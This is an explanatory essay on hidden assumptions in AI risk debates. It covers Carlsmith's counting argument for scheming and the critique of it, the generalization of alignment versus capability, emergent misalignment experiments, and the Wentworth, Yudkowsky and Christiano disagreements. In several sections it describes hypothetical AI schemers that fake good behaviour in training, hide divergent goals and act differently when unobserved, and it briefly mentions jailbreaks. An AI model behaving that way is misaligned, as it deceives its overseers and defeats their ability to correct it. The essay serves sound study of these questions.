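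Risk models are now more widely used, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) still describes both the structure of catastrophe scenarios and the values of their key parameters as contested. *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a chapter of a 2025 student thesis on automating MTAIR's work, says that each model took a lot of labour and represented only one worldview.

The team's main response was to find out how experts think before asking them for numbers. They adapted pile sorting, a method from anthropology in which an expert sorts cards with terms from the debate into groups and explains the choices. The expert can add cards or put the same card in several groups. This is a sensible way to look for differences in people's underlying models, because nobody has to accept ready-made categories. But the team still chose the starting terms, had tried the method only among themselves,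 and hadn't worked out how to present the results except through long qualitative discussion.

The team also planned to allow for "meta-uncertainties" not tied to any particular question in the model, such as whether anyone can forecast this far ahead and whether the team had drawn the right map. This could make everyone suitably less confident in the result, but Priya and Marcus wouldn't learn from it that the missing box is orthogonality. The team accepted that the conceptual model might be more valuable than the numbers.

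The paper presenting the 2023 model gives a more optimistic reply, based on a dispute over what to do with old oil platforms off Santa Barbara. Environmental groups, oil companies, fishermen and government agencies had been stuck for decades. Introducing a model turned the discussion towards specific assumptions and objectives, and 20 of 22 organisations eventually agreed on the same plan, which California made law. This is good evidence that a model can help people who distrust one another. But people arguing about alignment may not agree on basic concepts, such as what a goal-directed agent is, and the oil platform dispute presumably didn't have that problem.

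### Checking arguments against a list

A map contains only the premises that its makers thought of or heard others dispute. Conjecture's *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment*, which Adam Shimi wrote in 2022, takes a different approach. Shimi lists six assumptions that people carry over from ordinary science and engineering, often without noticing, and asks alignment researchers to check whether their work relies on them:

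- **Boundedness:** there is a known limit to what a solution must withstand, like the maximum load on a bridge.
- **Direct access:** researchers can experiment on the thing they are worried about.
- **Iteration:** they can fail safely and try again, as engineers did when testing the Apollo rockets.
- **Relaxed ergodicity:** averaging over how a system might behave now is a good guide to how it will behave later.
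- **Closedness:** they can study the system in isolation without leaving out anything important.
- **Newtonian behaviour:** the system responds to interventions in a straightforward, predictable way.

The list can reveal premises that an argument's author never considered. The argument "The model passed every safety test, so it is safe to release" relies on relaxed ergodicity, because the model has to behave in use much as it did in testing. It relies on closedness if the tests omit some of the ways the model could affect the world. If the developers trained away earlier failures, it also relies on Newtonian behaviour, because the training must have removed the bad tendency and not just taught the model to hide it.

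The assumptions can also fail together. Without a limit on how much damage an AI could do, nobody knows whether researchers could try again after the first failure. If they might not get a second chance, they can't safely wait until they have direct access to the dangerous system.

Shimi says that readers "don't have to accept the issues, just to grapple with them", but an appendix gives Conjecture's view that all six assumptions fail by default. The post came out of discussions at the company about why alignment is hard, and it explains some of what Alfour left implicit in a discussion with Christiano later that year. For example, Alfour's "phase shifts" are cases where relaxed ergodicity fails.

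The list therefore has its own background model. All six of its reasons for caution appeal to optimization, and most assume an AI that optimizes the world very strongly. The list includes the assumptions of someone who doubts that advanced AI will work this way, but omits the assumption they dispute. They could write a companion list of pessimists' assumptions, such as "a very capable system will search relentlessly for a way round any obstacle" and "no smaller failure will give warning of the first catastrophic one".

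### Open problems as true-or-false claims

In 2026 a LessWrong user posted an overview of alignment that tries to reduce each open problem to a claim that is either true or false. It covers eleven problems, including how to learn human values and how to keep an AI correctable. A table shows which research agendas have produced evidence on which problems, and a graph shows how the claims depend on one another. The author used language models to help search for research, summarise the problems and write computer-checkable proofs.

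Stating claims this precisely can expose a missing premise. In debate, a proposed method for supervising AI, two AI systems argue in front of a judge. The overview includes a proof that, in a small formal version of debate, the truth wins if the judge is correct, so anyone who relies on debate also needs to assume that nothing has compromised the judge. Considerations like this led the author to split the problem of keeping AI correctable into whether correction keeps working under pressure and whether the process for checking it is independent of the AI.

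A commenter who read the code objected that a result on debate was trivial because it gave only one example, in which the judge and the verdict were both wrong. The author conceded that the result was just a counterexample to the claim that debate always certifies the truth, and that another theorem had a misleading name. A more serious limitation is that the most disputed claims are axioms in the proofs. A computer can check that a conclusion follows from these axioms, but not that they are true or that a formal term such as "correction integrity" matches what other researchers mean by keeping humans in control.

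The table has a similar problem. An empty cell might mean that researchers have neglected a problem, that the problem no longer matters, or that the author didn't recognise relevant work because it used different terms. The author asked readers for corrections, and their feedback led to changes, including a substantial one in August 2026. The original graph had treated extrapolated volition (roughly, aligning AI with what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer) as an alternative route that could bypass five other problems. The author stopped treating it as a separate route.

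## Unstated assumptions about how trained models generalize

Like the discussion between Christiano and Alfour, the long dispute over the counting argument rests on unstated assumptions about generalization. The counting argument is one of the main reasons people give for expecting AI systems to scheme. Here we can write the missing premise as a number and see how much of the conclusion depends on it.

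### The argument as Carlsmith gave it

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, considers what goals a model might have if it performs well in training. Suppose its developers reward it for collecting gold coins. Four kinds of model would score highly:

- One wants the gold coins.
- One wants something that almost always comes with the coins.
- One wants the reward itself.
- One is a schemer, which wants something else and collects the coins as a means to power.

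The first three kinds of model need fairly specific goals. A schemer could want paperclips, staples or happiness, as long as its goal extended far enough into the future for power to be useful. In this sense there are "more" schemers than non-schemers among the models that do well in training, so other things being equal, training will probably produce a schemer. People also argue more broadly that many goals would lead a model to behave well in training and few of those goals are intended, so training will probably produce an unintended one.

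Carlsmith calls the inference from "more schemers" to "probably a schemer" the strict counting argument, and does not rely on it. Almost no arrangement of car parts is a working car, but people can still build cars because they don't arrange the parts at random. Training isn't random either, since developers use gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's internal numbers to improve its score. Suppose there were 2^100 scheming goals for every other goal, and each step of gradient descent could at least halve the number of remaining goals. If training favored non-schemers strongly enough to take even 100 extra steps to find one, those steps would overcome the ratio, and a very large training run may take more than a million steps.

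Carlsmith gives more weight to a "hazy" version of the counting argument. There seem to be lots of ways for a model to become a schemer and still score well, so without a strong reason to think training avoids schemers, the possibility deserves substantial weight. Carlsmith admits that this is unprincipled and informal. The argument depends on scheming being a good strategy, which it might not be if training would keep changing the model's goals even if the model schemed. A schemer also has to do extra reasoning about when to behave well, which could lower its score. Carlsmith's overall estimate of the chance of scheming was about 25%, for a model that pursues goals, understands its own situation and is somewhat more capable than a human.

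### What a count leaves out

A count gives a probability only once someone has specified what to count and how much weight to give each item. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) illustrates the choice of what to count with Bertrand's paradox. The problem is to find the probability that a straight line drawn at random across a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners touch the circle.

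If you pick the line's two endpoints at random on the circle, the answer is 1/3. If you pick a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at right angles to the radius, the answer is 1/2. If you pick the line's midpoint at random from anywhere inside the circle, the answer is 1/4. Each method treats all its options equally, but the options differ between methods, so the question has no answer until someone says how they are drawing the line.

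Goals are at least as hard to count. "Wants to make paperclips" could be one goal or a thousand, one for each size of paperclip. Counting kinds of model instead, and giving Carlsmith's four kinds equal weight, would put the chance of a schemer at 25%, which is also Carlsmith's estimate, though Carlsmith reached it differently. Carlsmith compares this kind of counting to guessing where Bob went for dinner in an area with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. If you don't know which food Bob prefers, the number of restaurants of each kind is some evidence, but it would be strange to treat every restaurant as equally likely.

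The second choice, how to weight the goals, can reverse the conclusion even when everyone agrees on the list. Suppose exactly 1,001 goals would earn a model a perfect score in training. One is the intended goal and the other 1,000 would make it a schemer. Give each scheming goal a weight of 1, and let w be the number of times more likely training is to find the intended goal than any particular scheming goal. Then:

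P(schemer) = 1,000 / (1,000 + w)

| What training favours | Chance of a schemer |
|---|---|
| Nothing: all 1,001 goals are equally likely (w = 1) | 99.9% |
| The intended goal, by 1,000 to 1 over each scheming goal | 50% |
| The intended goal, by 100,000 to 1 over each scheming goal | 1% |
| As in the row above, except that one scheming goal is twice as likely as the intended goal | 67% |

All four rows are consistent with the premise that 1,000 of the 1,001 goals lead to scheming. In the last row, nearly all the risk comes from one goal that training finds easily. The risk depends on how likely training is to find each goal. Someone who states only the count has left this out, much as Ruth and Omar left out the chance that an unsafe model would pass.

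### The overfitting objection

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that a counting argument would also imply, falsely, that networks almost always overfit. A network overfits when it fits its training examples but fails on new ones, and there are many more ways to do this than to get the new examples right.

One of their examples is a network that learns to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, and the network trains on only 992 pairs. A function that gets those 992 right could give any answer to the other 99,999,008. Almost every function that fits the training data is therefore wrong almost everywhere else, but real networks learn to add pairs they have never seen. The counting argument also implies that larger networks should do worse, since they can represent more of the bad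 functions. In practice, wider networks usually do better.

Belrose and Pope cite an experiment by Goldstein and colleagues to show that networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on everything else. Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to do this. These networks were almost perfect on the training data but scored below 53% on new data, where guessing would score 50%. Ordinary training reached 98.5% on new data, even though many of the bad networks had parameters close to those it found, so something other than the training data led it to avoid them.

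The inductive bias of training is its preference among solutions that fit the data equally well. In the example of the 1,001 goals, w is a crude measure of this bias. Belrose and Pope conclude that assuming equal weights is unjustified, and they put the chance of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

The objection succeeds against the strict argument. It less clearly justifies 0.1%, because showing that the weights are unequal doesn't show which goals have more weight. In the invented example, 0.1% requires a w of about a million, while Carlsmith's 25% requires a w of 3,000. Neither estimate came from a calculation like this. They also don't measure quite the same thing, since Carlsmith's applies only to models that pursue goals and understand their situation. But both imply weights that are far from equal, so the validity of counting is not the main difference between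 them.

### Counting programs instead of functions

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, replied that Belrose and Pope should have counted programs instead of functions, because many different programs can compute the same function. A function here is a list of which output goes with which input.

In Hubinger's example, a learner is given a set of points that lie on a straight line. It could find the line, or it could memorize the points and behave arbitrarily elsewhere. There are endless programs for either option, although there seems to be only one way to find the line. Adding comments or code that does nothing to a short program for the line produces another program for the same line.

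Suppose, for illustration, that every program is 100 bits long, that specifying the line takes 20 bits, and that memorizing the points takes 60. Programs that draw the line have 80 bits left that can be anything, so there are 2^80 of them. Programs that memorize have 40 bits left, which can be junk or can specify any behaviour away from the points, so there are 2^40 of them. The programs that draw the line outnumber the others by a factor of 2^40, or about a trillion. Counting programs equally therefore amounts to weighting functions by their simplicity, and it correctly predicts that networks generalize.

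A commenter on Belrose and Pope's post applied this simplicity argument to goals. A program that includes "the goal is helpfulness" needs extra bits to specify "helpfulness". A program that includes only "the goal is", and then reads whatever arbitrary data comes next as the goal, is shorter. If the system is capable enough to scheme, almost any goal it reads this way will give it a reason to behave well in training. On this view, the same simplicity that explains why networks learn to add is also a reason to expect schemers.

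One of the post's authors was not persuaded. Giving more weight to short programs is a substantial assumption about what is likely, and the author saw no reason why reasoning about idealized computers should apply to neural networks. Hubinger agreed that counting over a network's actual parameters would be better, but thought nobody understood them well enough to do it. The author said the right weighting would come from the distribution that developers use to set a network's parameters before training, and would not call the result a counting argument. They nearly agreed on what someone would need to calculate, though neither of them could do the calculation.

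The exchange also suggests that people had been accepting or rejecting the counting argument without knowing whether its defenders were counting parameters or functions. Hubinger said that the counting arguments he liked had always been about parameters. Another commenter, who had worked in the field for years, had discussed the post's ideas with dozens of people, and none of them had mentioned an argument like Hubinger's.

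### What each side assumes about inductive bias

Carlsmith replied that the evidence on overfitting shows that training favors some type of model, but not whether schemers belong to that type. The two sides seem to disagree on this point.

Belrose and Pope liken a schemer to an overfitted network, which behaves one way in training and another outside it. They point out that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change slightly, but a schemer would have to change its behaviour dramatically in response to a subtle sign that it could now escape. They also argue that scheming takes long chains of if-then reasoning, which would be hard to build in a deep network because it works like a collection of shallower ones.

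Carlsmith points out that a schemer pursues the same goal in training and afterwards. Its behaviour changes because its opportunities change, just as someone who wants to win at chess makes different moves in different positions. On this view, a schemer has generalized well from a goal that nobody wanted it to have. Both sides can accept that training favours simple, consistent solutions but disagree about whether this applies to the model's behaviour or to the goal behind it.

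Whether we can count the goals a trained model might have depends on what a goal is. Belrose and Pope accuse people who worry about scheming of imagining a "goal slot" inside the model, which could hold any goal while the rest of the model stayed the same. They think a goal is only a way of describing patterns in behaviour. For example, a frog snaps at flies and also at small black dots, which in its pond are usually flies. They think there is no further fact about whether the frog is aiming at flies or at dots. If the same is true of AI systems, there is no list of goals to count, and a system that behaves well in every situation it is likely to meet is aligned in every way that matters.

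Carlsmith answers that people buy tickets to New York because they want to go there, and that this explains the purchase in a way that a list of their habits would not. This seems right for people, but whether it is right for a future AI system depends on how much the system plans. Carlsmith assumes from the start that it plans a lot when he gives his 25% estimate for scheming. Someone who doubts that assumption could accept every step of the argument and still think scheming very unlikely.

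A small experiment shows how hard it is to settle this with simple systems. Langosco and colleagues trained an AI to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level, and it learned to go right instead. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training levels fixed the problem. A reviewer of Belrose and Pope's post took this as evidence against the broad counting argument, since countless strange goals would also have fitted the new levels, yet the AI learned the intended one. Another reviewer replied that this AI was far too simple to scheme. A system that could scheme would collect the coin wherever it was, whatever its goal was.

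### Whether alignment or competence carries over better

The counting argument is part of a wider dispute about how models behave in situations unlike their training. Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, argues that capabilities generalize better than alignment, and that any workable plan for alignment will probably have to deal with this. Others think alignment generalizes better than capabilities.

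The slogan has at least two meanings. It could mean that a model's skills work in a wider range of situations than its good intentions do, or that ordinary training reliably produces general skills but doesn't reliably produce good intentions in the first place. A person could accept the second claim and deny the first, because a model that really was honest might stay honest in situations where its skills no longer worked.

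*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire AI, mainly defends the second meaning. One reason it gives is that almost any training task rewards intelligence, even if the developers set it up badly. If they meant to train a model on weather data and accidentally gave it Spanish Wikipedia, it would still learn something useful. Alignment needs much more precise feedback. If the people rating a model's answers prefer agreeable answers to sincere ones, a sincere model will get a lower score than a flattering one.

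This also changes the counting argument. The example of the 1,001 goals assumed that the intended goal would earn a perfect score. If the feedback is flawed, the intended goal may not be on the list, in which case an inductive bias that only chooses among the highest-scoring goals can't select it.

The essay's other reason is that mistakes in competence tend to correct themselves. Suppose a model has picked up the false rule that answers to logarithm problems start with a 2. When its code fails or its simulated bridge falls down, it can trace the error and drop the rule. If it has instead picked up a desire to make people psychologically dependent on it, it might notice the desire, but nothing in the outside world will show it that this is a mistake. It can only judge the desire by its other desires, which may also be slightly wrong.

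Optimists tend to assume instead that training a model to do something in one situation makes it more likely to do similar things in similar situations. Among their many examples is one from a reviewer of Belrose and Pope's post, who mentions that AI assistants follow instructions in other languages even when their training examples for instruction-following were in English. An optimist can call this alignment carrying over, because the model still does what people ask, while a pessimist can call it competence, because the model kept its ability to understand the request. Both are using the words correctly, so they could exchange examples like this for a long time without resolving their disagreement.

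Jailbreaks are also disputed evidence. A model tricked into ignoring its safety training stays as capable as before, which looks like clear evidence that competence is more robust than safety training. But an optimist may reply that a jailbreak is a deliberate attack, and so is weak evidence of how the model will treat users who aren't attacking it.

Belrose and Pope go further than most, writing that deep learning is strongly biased towards networks that generalize as people want, since it would have no economic value otherwise. A commenter objected that developers have simply become good at predicting how networks will generalize. When a model does something unwanted, they work out what was missing from the training data, add it and try again. Both explanations fit deep learning's commercial success, but they have different implications for failures that developers can't see. Such failures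 should be rare if the bias itself favours what people want, but if developers succeed by noticing and fixing failures, their success is weak evidence about how many go unnoticed.

Both camps also use evolution as an example. The Goodfire essay points out that people try to calm their nerves before an exam, because nerves get in the way of something they want. But they don't try to correct their enjoyment of sex with condoms, even though sexual desire evolved because it led to children. Belrose and Pope say that evolution, like training, only has to produce the right behaviour in situations that are likely to come up. A commenter answered with South Korea's fertility rate, which had fallen to 0.78 children per woman. Human desires evolved in situations that did not include contraception.

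Optimists therefore seem to assume that the situations that matter will resemble ones developers have trained on, or that developers will get a chance to train on any that don't. Pessimists seem to assume that the most important situation will be new, and that it will come when the system is too capable for anyone to correct.

### Two results and how each camp can read them

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports an attempt to make good behaviour generalize through midtraining, an extra stage between a model's initial training on a huge amount of text and the later training that makes it a useful assistant. The researchers trained models on documents meant to make them either more aligned or more misaligned. The two kinds of training had different effects on tests that closely resembled the documents. The gap narrowed as the tests became less similar to them, and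 scores were about the same on realistic chat and agent tests.

A pessimist can say that good behaviour faded as soon as the situation changed, just as they expected. An optimist can say that bad behaviour faded too, so a model's conduct in realistic settings probably depends on its training in realistic settings, which developers control. OpenAI describes these as early negative results, and they count against the hope that this kind of midtraining is enough by itself. They don't show whether alignment carries over less well than competence, because the comparison was between two sets of documents about alignment.

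The other result concerns emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly in many unrelated situations. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule for one narrow task, looking for a model that learned the task as well but stayed better aligned elsewhere. They did not find a convincing one. They were able to predict how aligned a model's answers would be after the narrow training from its internal activity on the test questions beforehand.

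This bears directly on inductive bias because it compares solutions that fit the training data about equally well. A pessimist would say it shows that training repeatedly produces a solution nobody asked for when a narrower one would presumably have been enough. To an optimist, it shows that the outcome is consistent and partly predictable, unlike a goal drawn at random from a huge list. The optimist might add that if bad examples make a model generally bad, good examples should make it generally good. OpenAI's result is a reason to doubt that inference, though it came from a different training method.

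Zhang and colleagues make equal weights look even less plausible, but hardly anyone in the dispute was defending those. Their result leaves open whether training would favour the intended goal in a system capable of scheming. The two camps could learn more by writing down their predictions before the next experiment. Suppose developers trained a model on good behaviour in realistic agent tasks. Both camps might expect its scores on similar tasks to improve, so an improvement would not help decide between them. They would probably disagree about how the model would act in an unfamiliar situation where it was confident that nobody was checking. To test this, researchers would have to convince the model that it was unobserved while they observed it.

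## Unstated assumptions about optimization and capabilities

The dispute over the counting argument came down to one missing number, the weight that training gives to each goal. But people who argue about AI risk usually disagree about many things at once. The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks many of these disagreements can come from one small difference, which he calls a delta.

### Deltas and cruxes

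In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth asks readers to imagine each person's picture of the world as a computer program. Two people run the same program, but one setting is 5 in the first copy and 0.3 in the second. That one difference could change many outputs, so the two people would disagree about many subjects. Finding the setting would be more useful than arguing about those subjects one at a time.

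Unlike a crux, which is tied to a particular conclusion, a delta explains a whole pattern of beliefs. Wentworth tests a proposed delta by changing the setting in his own model, working out what follows, and checking whether the result resembles the other person's views.

Ruth, who assumed that an unsafe model would pass their tests 5% of the time, and Omar, who assumed 90%, have a delta in this sense. They would disagree about more than whether to release the model. Before the tests, Ruth would give the model a 52.5% chance of passing and Omar would give it 95%, so Omar would see less point in paying for the tests. They would probably also disagree about whether governments should require such tests and whether a company that relies on them is being careless.

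One person can look for a delta alone, whereas finding a double crux takes two. Working alone is convenient, but it risks attributing a belief to the other person that they don't recognise.

### Whether an AI would share human concepts

Wentworth's best guess is that Yudkowsky rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis, the claim that most human concepts have a faithful and reasonably short translation into whatever concepts a powerful AI uses internally. Wentworth thinks the hypothesis is probably true but gives Yudkowsky's side a 10–20% chance of being basically right.

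If AIs don't have equivalents of human concepts, most technical plans for alignment fail for the same reason. Developers can't give such an AI human values, or even get it to follow instructions reliably. Researchers who study its internal workings will find only rough correlations with anything they understand. An AI that cared about "humans" would care about its own version of the concept, and might replace real people with something that fitted it better. A smart enough AI would also realise that its goals would diverge from ours, which would give it a reason to hide them. Wentworth says that in that case he would find a 99% chance of doom entirely reasonable.

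Yudkowsky replied that this was only part of the disagreement. He wouldn't be surprised to find thoughts about electrons inside an AI, since electrons are part of the world that any mind has to predict. He expects much larger differences in concepts that depend on the mind doing the thinking. For example, people call something "easy to understand" partly because it takes them little effort, and an AI might have nothing that corresponds to effort. Yudkowsky thinks that human values, and the idea of an AI that accepts correction, depend heavily on such concepts.

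But he guessed that more of the disagreement was about whether machine learning can reliably point an AI at any goal its builders choose, even if the AI has a suitable concept of that goal. This is close to the dispute about how trained models generalize. Wentworth answered that he didn't expect machine learning to do this either. His hopes depend on other methods, and he expects roughly one more advance as big as the transformer, the network design behind current language models, before AI takes off.

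Wentworth and Yudkowsky agree about the problem that Yudkowsky thought divided them. Their remaining disagreement may rest on a different assumption, that someone will find a better way to choose an AI's goals in time. Wentworth's optimism seems to need this assumption, but his original post doesn't mention it. An AI could understand human values perfectly, as it might have to in order to predict people, and still not care about them.

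### Whether checking is easier than producing

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth guesses that Christiano thinks checking a solution is generally easy. Wentworth then applies this belief to a wide range of subjects, starting with the things in Wentworth's own house.

Wentworth thinks that if he thoroughly researched a random object, such as his keyboard or his fridge, he would usually find flaws that make his life worse and would have been worth paying to fix. Buyers don't notice these flaws, so manufacturers have little reason to fix them. He thinks Christiano would expect objects with such flaws to be the exception.

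The same difference affects their plans for AI. Christiano expects people to hand much of the alignment work over to AI systems, which makes sense if people can tell good work from bad. Wentworth expects that work to have important flaws that nobody knows to look for. Christiano has also described an idealised bureaucracy, called HCH, in which a person splits a question between several AIs, which split their parts between further AIs, until the pieces are small enough to answer immediately. This is a natural idea if you think delegation basically works, but Wentworth thinks it repeats the usual problems of delegation at every level.

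Wentworth connects the disagreement over whether users can easily recognise bad software to how suddenly AI will improve. If they can't, a lot of existing software is probably much worse than it could be, and an AI that surpassed people at designing algorithms could quickly make AI itself many times more efficient. If they can, programmers have already made most of the easy improvements, so progress should be smoother.

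Several readers objected to how Wentworth described the other side. One who shares Christiano's view commented on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* that the claim is only that checking is easier than producing, not that checking is easy. Another pointed out that it is much easier to sit in a chair and see whether it is comfortable than to make one. Wentworth replied that he had often got a sore neck at a desk without realising that the position of the chair and screen was the cause. People can easily check some properties of a chair, but not all the ones that matter. If an AI has even one property that people must check to survive but can't, that is enough to block the plan of delegating alignment.

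They also disagreed about what computer science shows. NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and most experts believe that some of these problems can't be solved quickly. Wentworth thinks this gives people a misleading intuition, because NP only includes problems with easily checked solutions. He couldn't, for example, write a program to test whether a fridge was the best one for him by his own long-term values. Someone replied that choosing a fridge isn't a problem in the mathematical sense, so the theory has little bearing on it.

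An example with invented numbers shows how both sides could be right. Suppose a safety plan takes 1,000 hours to write and 200 hours to check, and the check finds 90% of fatal flaws. Checking takes a fifth as long as writing, so delegation saves a great deal of work. But if half of the plans an AI writes have a fatal flaw, about 9% of the plans that pass the check will still have one. This might be a big improvement on what people could write themselves in the time available, but a terrible risk if they could wait instead. The two sides may therefore be comparing delegation with different alternatives without saying which.

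Wentworth says his view is testable, but testing it would take a lot of work because it makes weak predictions about many things. He also gives Christiano almost no chance of being right about it, which seems far too confident for a belief he has attributed to someone else and which at least one person on the other side doesn't recognise. Christiano doesn't seem to have replied. A commenter noted that he had withdrawn from public discussion of AI safety after going to work for the US government.

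### Whether rationality has an exact theory

Some of the disagreement about goal-directed AI may come from an assumption about what intelligence is. According to *Something like realism about rationality*, a page on a personal wiki, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo introduced the phrase "realism about rationality" in September 2018. Ngo used it for a mindset that he didn't share but thought was common among people worried about AI.

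Ngo explained realism about rationality by comparing two scientific concepts. Physicists can define momentum with a short equation and prove things about it. Biologists need the concept of evolutionary fitness just as much, but no one can write a simple equation for the fitness of a particular animal, because it depends on the animal's whole body and everything around it. Realists think intelligence is more like momentum, and that a simple but powerful theory of it exists.

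Someone who accepts this will tend to expect a very intelligent AI to be an agent with consistent beliefs and goals, because a mind that reasons better should come closer to the theory's ideal. They can then study the ideal to predict how a superintelligent AI would behave before anyone builds one. If ideal agents seek power for almost any goal, advanced AI probably will too. It also seems sensible to them to ask what a person would want if that person became much wiser, since there should be a correct way to extend the person's present values.

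Someone who rejects realism about rationality can expect an AI to become much smarter than people and still be made of parts that don't fit together neatly. Its goals might always contain contradictions. Proofs about ideal agents would then be a poor guide to the first dangerous systems, and researchers would learn more from experiments on real ones. Ngo gave this as a reason for scepticism about agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents that MIRI was known for. The "convergent rationality" box in Cottier and Shah's 2019 diagram covers part of the same question, but the diagram doesn't show how many other answers depend on it.

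Some of the people Ngo was describing rejected the description. Abram Demski, who worked on agent foundations at MIRI, called it a straw man. He thought rationality was probably more like fitness than momentum, but that this was no reason to stop studying it, since biologists learned a great deal from the theory of evolution. Another researcher in the field didn't believe in one true theory of rationality, but thought trying to make AI safe was hopeless while people were so confused about what intelligence and agency are. Others defended something like realism. One argued that fitness has a good mathematical theory, even though the fitness of a particular animal is hard to calculate.

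Demski and Shah then tried to find the real disagreement. Shah argued that people build complicated things in layers, and that each layer has to be extremely reliable for the next to rest on it. A programmer who adds two numbers doesn't need to think about the circuits that do the addition. As an illustration, if each layer works 99% of the time, a stack of 20 works 82% of the time, but at 90% per layer it works only 12% of the time. Shah asked whether any theory of rationality is precise enough to build on in this way. He guessed that none is and that Demski would disagree, and Demski accepted this as a crux.

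It may not have been a crux in the strict sense. Shah added that changing his mind about it would be a significant update but wouldn't make him think MIRI's research was the better choice. Demski also had a different reason for doing the research. He was pessimistic about any approach to alignment that didn't involve a better understanding of intelligence, so he worked on the assumption that such an understanding was possible in time to be useful. According to the wiki page, people even disagree about what the disagreement is.

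Ngo later changed sides. In the AXRP episode *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (2022), he discussed the hope of finding a more precise theory of intelligence and used energy as a comparison. In a comment on Altair's 2025 essay *Agent foundations*, he wrote that his position had changed dramatically and that he now basically endorsed something very close to what he used to call rationality realism. He also thought that people should treat sociology and ethics much more like physics, which suggests that the assumption affects much more than AI.

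### Whether AI will improve suddenly

Alignment Newsletter's *Why AI risk might be solved without additional intervention*, from January 2020, summarises interviews with four researchers who were fairly optimistic about AI, including Shah and Christiano. In it, Shah explained what divides him from pessimists. He saw about a 90% chance that AI would not cause an existential catastrophe, even without extra work by people focused on the long-term future. He expected researchers to notice problems in advance and fix them, since nobody wants to build a misaligned AI.

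Shah said his biggest disagreement with pessimists was about whether AI would improve gradually. Critics often call the alternative "foom", which *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* defines as an AI becoming vastly more intelligent within days or hours and then disempowering humanity. Shah put the chance of doom at about 70% if AI did improve suddenly, though he was very unsure of this figure.

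Shah's two numbers imply a third that he didn't state. If the total risk is 10% and the risk given a sudden jump is 70%, the chance of a sudden jump can't be more than one in seven, or about 14%. Suppose he put it at 10%. The risk without a jump would then be about 3%:

0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.033 = 10%

A person who agreed with Shah about both kinds of world, but thought a sudden jump was 50% likely, would put the total risk at about 37%. The two might argue for a long time about whether developers are careful enough, even though they agree about that.

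In the comments, Wentworth asked whether Shah thought people would be able to try things and correct their mistakes as long as there was no foom, and that this would probably be enough. Shah mostly agreed, but added that powerful AI might not pursue goals at all, in which case there might be no problem. If there was a problem, he said, people would get evidence of it and could agree not to build the dangerous systems.

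Wentworth thought that an extremely capable AI without goals could be just as dangerous as one with them, because people might not be able to tell it what they wanted. He used an example from the designer Don Norman, which he explains more fully in *Interfaces as a Scarce Resource*. A fridge's owner wants to set the temperature of each of its two compartments, but the fridge has only one thermostat and one cooling unit, and its controls change how the cold air is divided between the compartments. The fridge has no goals, but its owner still can't easily get the temperatures they want. A similar misunderstanding could kill everyone if the machine were able to rearrange the world.

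Shah asked why people couldn't just talk to the AI, which would presumably know what they meant. Wentworth answered that writing a program that knows what people mean is roughly the whole alignment problem, because an AI could in principle predict the world by reasoning about molecules, without ever thinking of people as having intentions. Shah expected real systems to understand what people meant, but both agreed that the central problem was getting an AI to act on that understanding. Shah thought an imperfect solution would be enough, because an AI of roughly human intelligence would let people correct it, and they could improve their methods as the AI became more capable.

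By this point, the argument about goals and interfaces depended on how fast AI would improve. Wentworth wrote that only foom mattered, because without it people could probably learn from their mistakes even if AI had goals, and with it a lack of goals wouldn't help much. Shah mostly agreed, and said most of his arguments didn't work in a world with foom.

Wentworth suspected that the difference came from a deeper disagreement about how much computing power AGI needs. He expected a human-level AI to run on an ordinary laptop once people had the key ideas. Shah also thought this would happen eventually, but only after people had built other human-level AIs that needed far more computing power. Neither explained why this matters, but it's probably because the world already has far more computing power than AGI needs if a laptop is enough. Whoever found the missing ideas could then immediately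 run huge numbers of copies or a much larger version. If the first AGI needs a large share of the world's best computers, a sudden jump is less likely, and people should see weaker versions first.

This assumption is closely related to realism about rationality. Robin Hanson, another of the researchers in the newsletter, expected intelligence to be a large collection of specialised tools that people would have to find one by one, and thought AGI was probably centuries away. He thought AI could advance suddenly if intelligence were instead one simple thing that someone could discover. Shah, whose view was somewhere in between, thought a few underlying abilities explain most of what people can do, so an AI that gradually acquired them might seem to overtake people at many tasks all at once.

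The commenter Ofer suggested that a jump in capabilities could happen without any single brilliant idea. A company might spend a billion dollars on an automated search through neural network designs, and the search might find AGI. Shah replied that designs that almost work should be more common than designs that work. If they were ten times as common, a random search would find a near miss first about ten times out of eleven. Ofer answered that real searches aren't random and sometimes succeed by luck. Even this narrow question about foom therefore depends on an assumption about how closely real searches resemble random ones.

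### "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology"

"AI 2027", by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others, describes a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and soon build superintelligence. "AI as Normal Technology", by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did. In November 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen wrote a joint essay with Narayanan and Kapoor about what they had in common. They agreed that alignment was unsolved, that people shouldn't let AI control critical systems, and that governments should be able to track what AI companies are doing. They also agreed that AI would be a fairly normal technology until someone built AGI in a strong sense, and that such AGI would not be normal if it arrived soon.

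The "AI 2027" group still disagreed with Narayanan and Kapoor about what happens when AI automates AI research. The group expected progress to speed up dramatically around that point, though without a break in the trend, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected the effects to remain gradual. Both sides could support many of the same policies despite expecting very different futures.

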